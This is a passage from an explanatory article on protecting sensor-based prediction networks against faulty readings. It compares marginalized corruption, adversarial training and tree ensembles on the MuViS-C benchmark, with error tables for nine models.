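| Linear, squared error | any with known mean and covariance | exact, with a direct solution for the weights |
| Linear, exponential loss | independent across inputs, from a family that includes Gaussian and Poisson noise and zeroing | exact, but an optimiser has to find the weights; each gradient takes about twice as long |
| Linear, logistic loss | the same | only approximations and upper bounds; each gradient takes about ten times as long |
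| Non-linear network | none in general | no formula, so the program has to sample |

In an experiment on book reviews, the error fell as the number of explicit copies grew and was lowest with the formula. The formula also made classifiers substantially more robust, with all three losses, on handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels, a stand-in for failing sensors. However, they chose the settings separately for each deletion rate, using validation images with the same rate, so the test assumes that the engineer knows in advance how many inputs will fail.

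*Kernel Mean Estimation by Marginalized Corrupted Distributions* (2021) extends the idea to kernel methods, which work with similarities between examples. The idea offers little for the deep networks in MuViS-C, because a fault passes through many non-linear layers before reaching the linear output layer, and no general formula gives the mean and covariance of what arrives there. An engineer can get the exact average only with a linear model, and MuViS-C did not test one, so it is unclear how much accuracy would be lost.

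### Training against the worst small disturbance

Adversarial training needs no list of faults. The engineer sets a bound $\epsilon$ on the change to any single reading, and the network trains on the most harmful disturbance within that bound:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{|\delta_{tc}|\le\epsilon}\ \bigl(f_\theta(X_i+\delta)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

The inner maximum is a search over all disturbances $\delta$, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. MuViS-C does the search with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random disturbance within the bound. Each step moves the readings in the direction that increases the error, then moves any reading that has left the bound back to the edge of the bound.

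A network that withstood every disturbance within the bound would also withstand every fault within it, including faults nobody had thought of. But most faults exceed the bound. Brandt and colleagues allowed bounds of up to 0.3 standard deviations, while their faults reach 3. A bias stays within the largest bound at only 2 of the 20 severities, 0.05 and 0.10. Raising the bound to 3 would not help, because the search could then change every reading on every channel by three standard deviations, which would leave hardly any information.

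A real fault is large but confined to one channel, whereas the search spreads small changes over all of them. In a linear model, the worst disturbance moves the estimate by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. For the two identical sensors, this equals $\epsilon$ whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, so adversarial training does not favor either pair. But a bias of 3 on the first sensor moves the estimate by 3 with the first pair and by 1.5 with the second. Adversarial training does rule out weights of 5 and −4, for which the worst disturbance moves the estimate by $9\epsilon$.

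Even so, adversarial training gave TST some protection against faults well outside the bound. Compared with the ordinary TST, its average error was 21 per cent lower under hard faults, 17 per cent lower under bias and only 3 per cent lower under noise. It was 17 per cent higher under outliers and 27 per cent higher under soft trimming, probably because its clean error was higher. One likely reason for the gains is that a network that reacts less to small changes often reacts less to large ones. The tuning may also have helped, because Brandt and colleagues chose the bound and the other settings by the results under bias, noise and mean replacement. The method was therefore not entirely independent of the fault list.

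Van der Maaten and colleagues argue that worst-case training in general is complicated, takes a lot of computation and prepares a model for situations that almost never occur. They describe an earlier method by Globerson and Roweis that is closer to sensor failure, because it searches for the most harmful set of inputs to delete. An engineer could instead search for the most harmful whole channels to delete, or the most harmful offset of up to 3 on any one channel. The bound would match the faults much better, but the engineer would again have to decide which faults to include.

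### Choosing a model that is less fragile

XGBoost and CatBoost, the two tree ensembles in MuViS-C, had no special training. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the brake signal at a certain time step is above 0.7, and outputs a fixed number at the end of each path. Both use gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the final estimate is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

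A faulty reading affects such a model only if it changes the answer to a question. Once a reading is above every threshold, it makes no difference whether it is 3 or 300. The estimate also cannot exceed the sum of each tree's largest value, whereas a linear model's error grows without limit. This probably explains part of the trees' robustness, but Brandt and colleagues did not test the cause.

The table compares all nine models over the ten fault types. Each of the two error columns is normalised separately by the best model on each dataset, so errors are comparable only within a column.

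| Model | Relative degradation | Clean error | Error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TST, adversarial training | 1.253 | 1.764 | 1.430 |
| TST, fault pretraining | 1.272 | 1.601 | 1.318 |
| XGBoost | 1.281 | 1.449 | 1.202 |
| CatBoost | 1.385 | 1.297 | 1.162 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.395 | 1.889 | 1.705 |
| TST, input sensor dropout | 1.482 | 1.687 | 1.618 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.529 | 1.222 | 1.209 |
| TST, ordinary training | 1.716 | 1.329 | 1.476 |
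| ModernTCN | 2.112 | 1.027 | 1.403 |

Adversarial training gives the lowest relative degradation, but five models have lower errors under faults. One of the five, ModernTCN, has the highest relative degradation. Adversarial training cut TST's relative degradation by 27 per cent but its error under faults by only 3 per cent.

As with input sensor dropout, much of the fall in relative degradation comes from the higher clean error. A model that always predicts the average, regardless of its sensor readings, has a perfect relative degradation of 1, but on heart rate it would be wrong by about 23 beats per minute. Adversarial training moved TST toward this extreme. It lowered relative degradation on heart rate from 1.817 to 1.175, but raised the error from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute on clean data and from 12.5 to 15.4 under faults, so someone wearing the wristband would have been better off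 with the untreated network in both situations.

The tree ensembles are a stronger option because they also do well in absolute terms. CatBoost has the lowest average error under faults, and its clean error is slightly below the ordinary TST's. But the choice depends on the task. On heart rate, XGBoost's error was 9.5 beats on clean data and 12.4 under faults, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 for ModernTCN. On tyre temperature, XGBoost did no better than a constant prediction for at least one combination of fault and channel, even at the lowest severity tested.

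The top models' results are too close to rank them. With nine datasets and one training run per model, none of the three protected versions of TST was significantly better than the strongest models without protection. The best model also depends on the fault. Relative degradation was lowest with fault pretraining under bias, hard faults and both kinds of drift; with adversarial training under both kinds of scaling; with input sensor dropout under both kinds of trimming; and with XGBoost under noise and outliers.

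A reliable detector also changes the ranking. If the software replaces every faulty channel with that channel's average, TST with input sensor dropout has the lowest overall error, 1.072 on the normalised scale, ahead of CatBoost at 1.195 and XGBoost at 1.209. Without a detector, that model is the second worst of the nine.

Brandt and colleagues applied the three protective methods only to TST, so we don't know how much fault augmentation would help a model that is already robust. Trees could also train on faulty data, but boosting programs usually use a fixed table of examples, so the engineer would probably have to store the corrupted copies.
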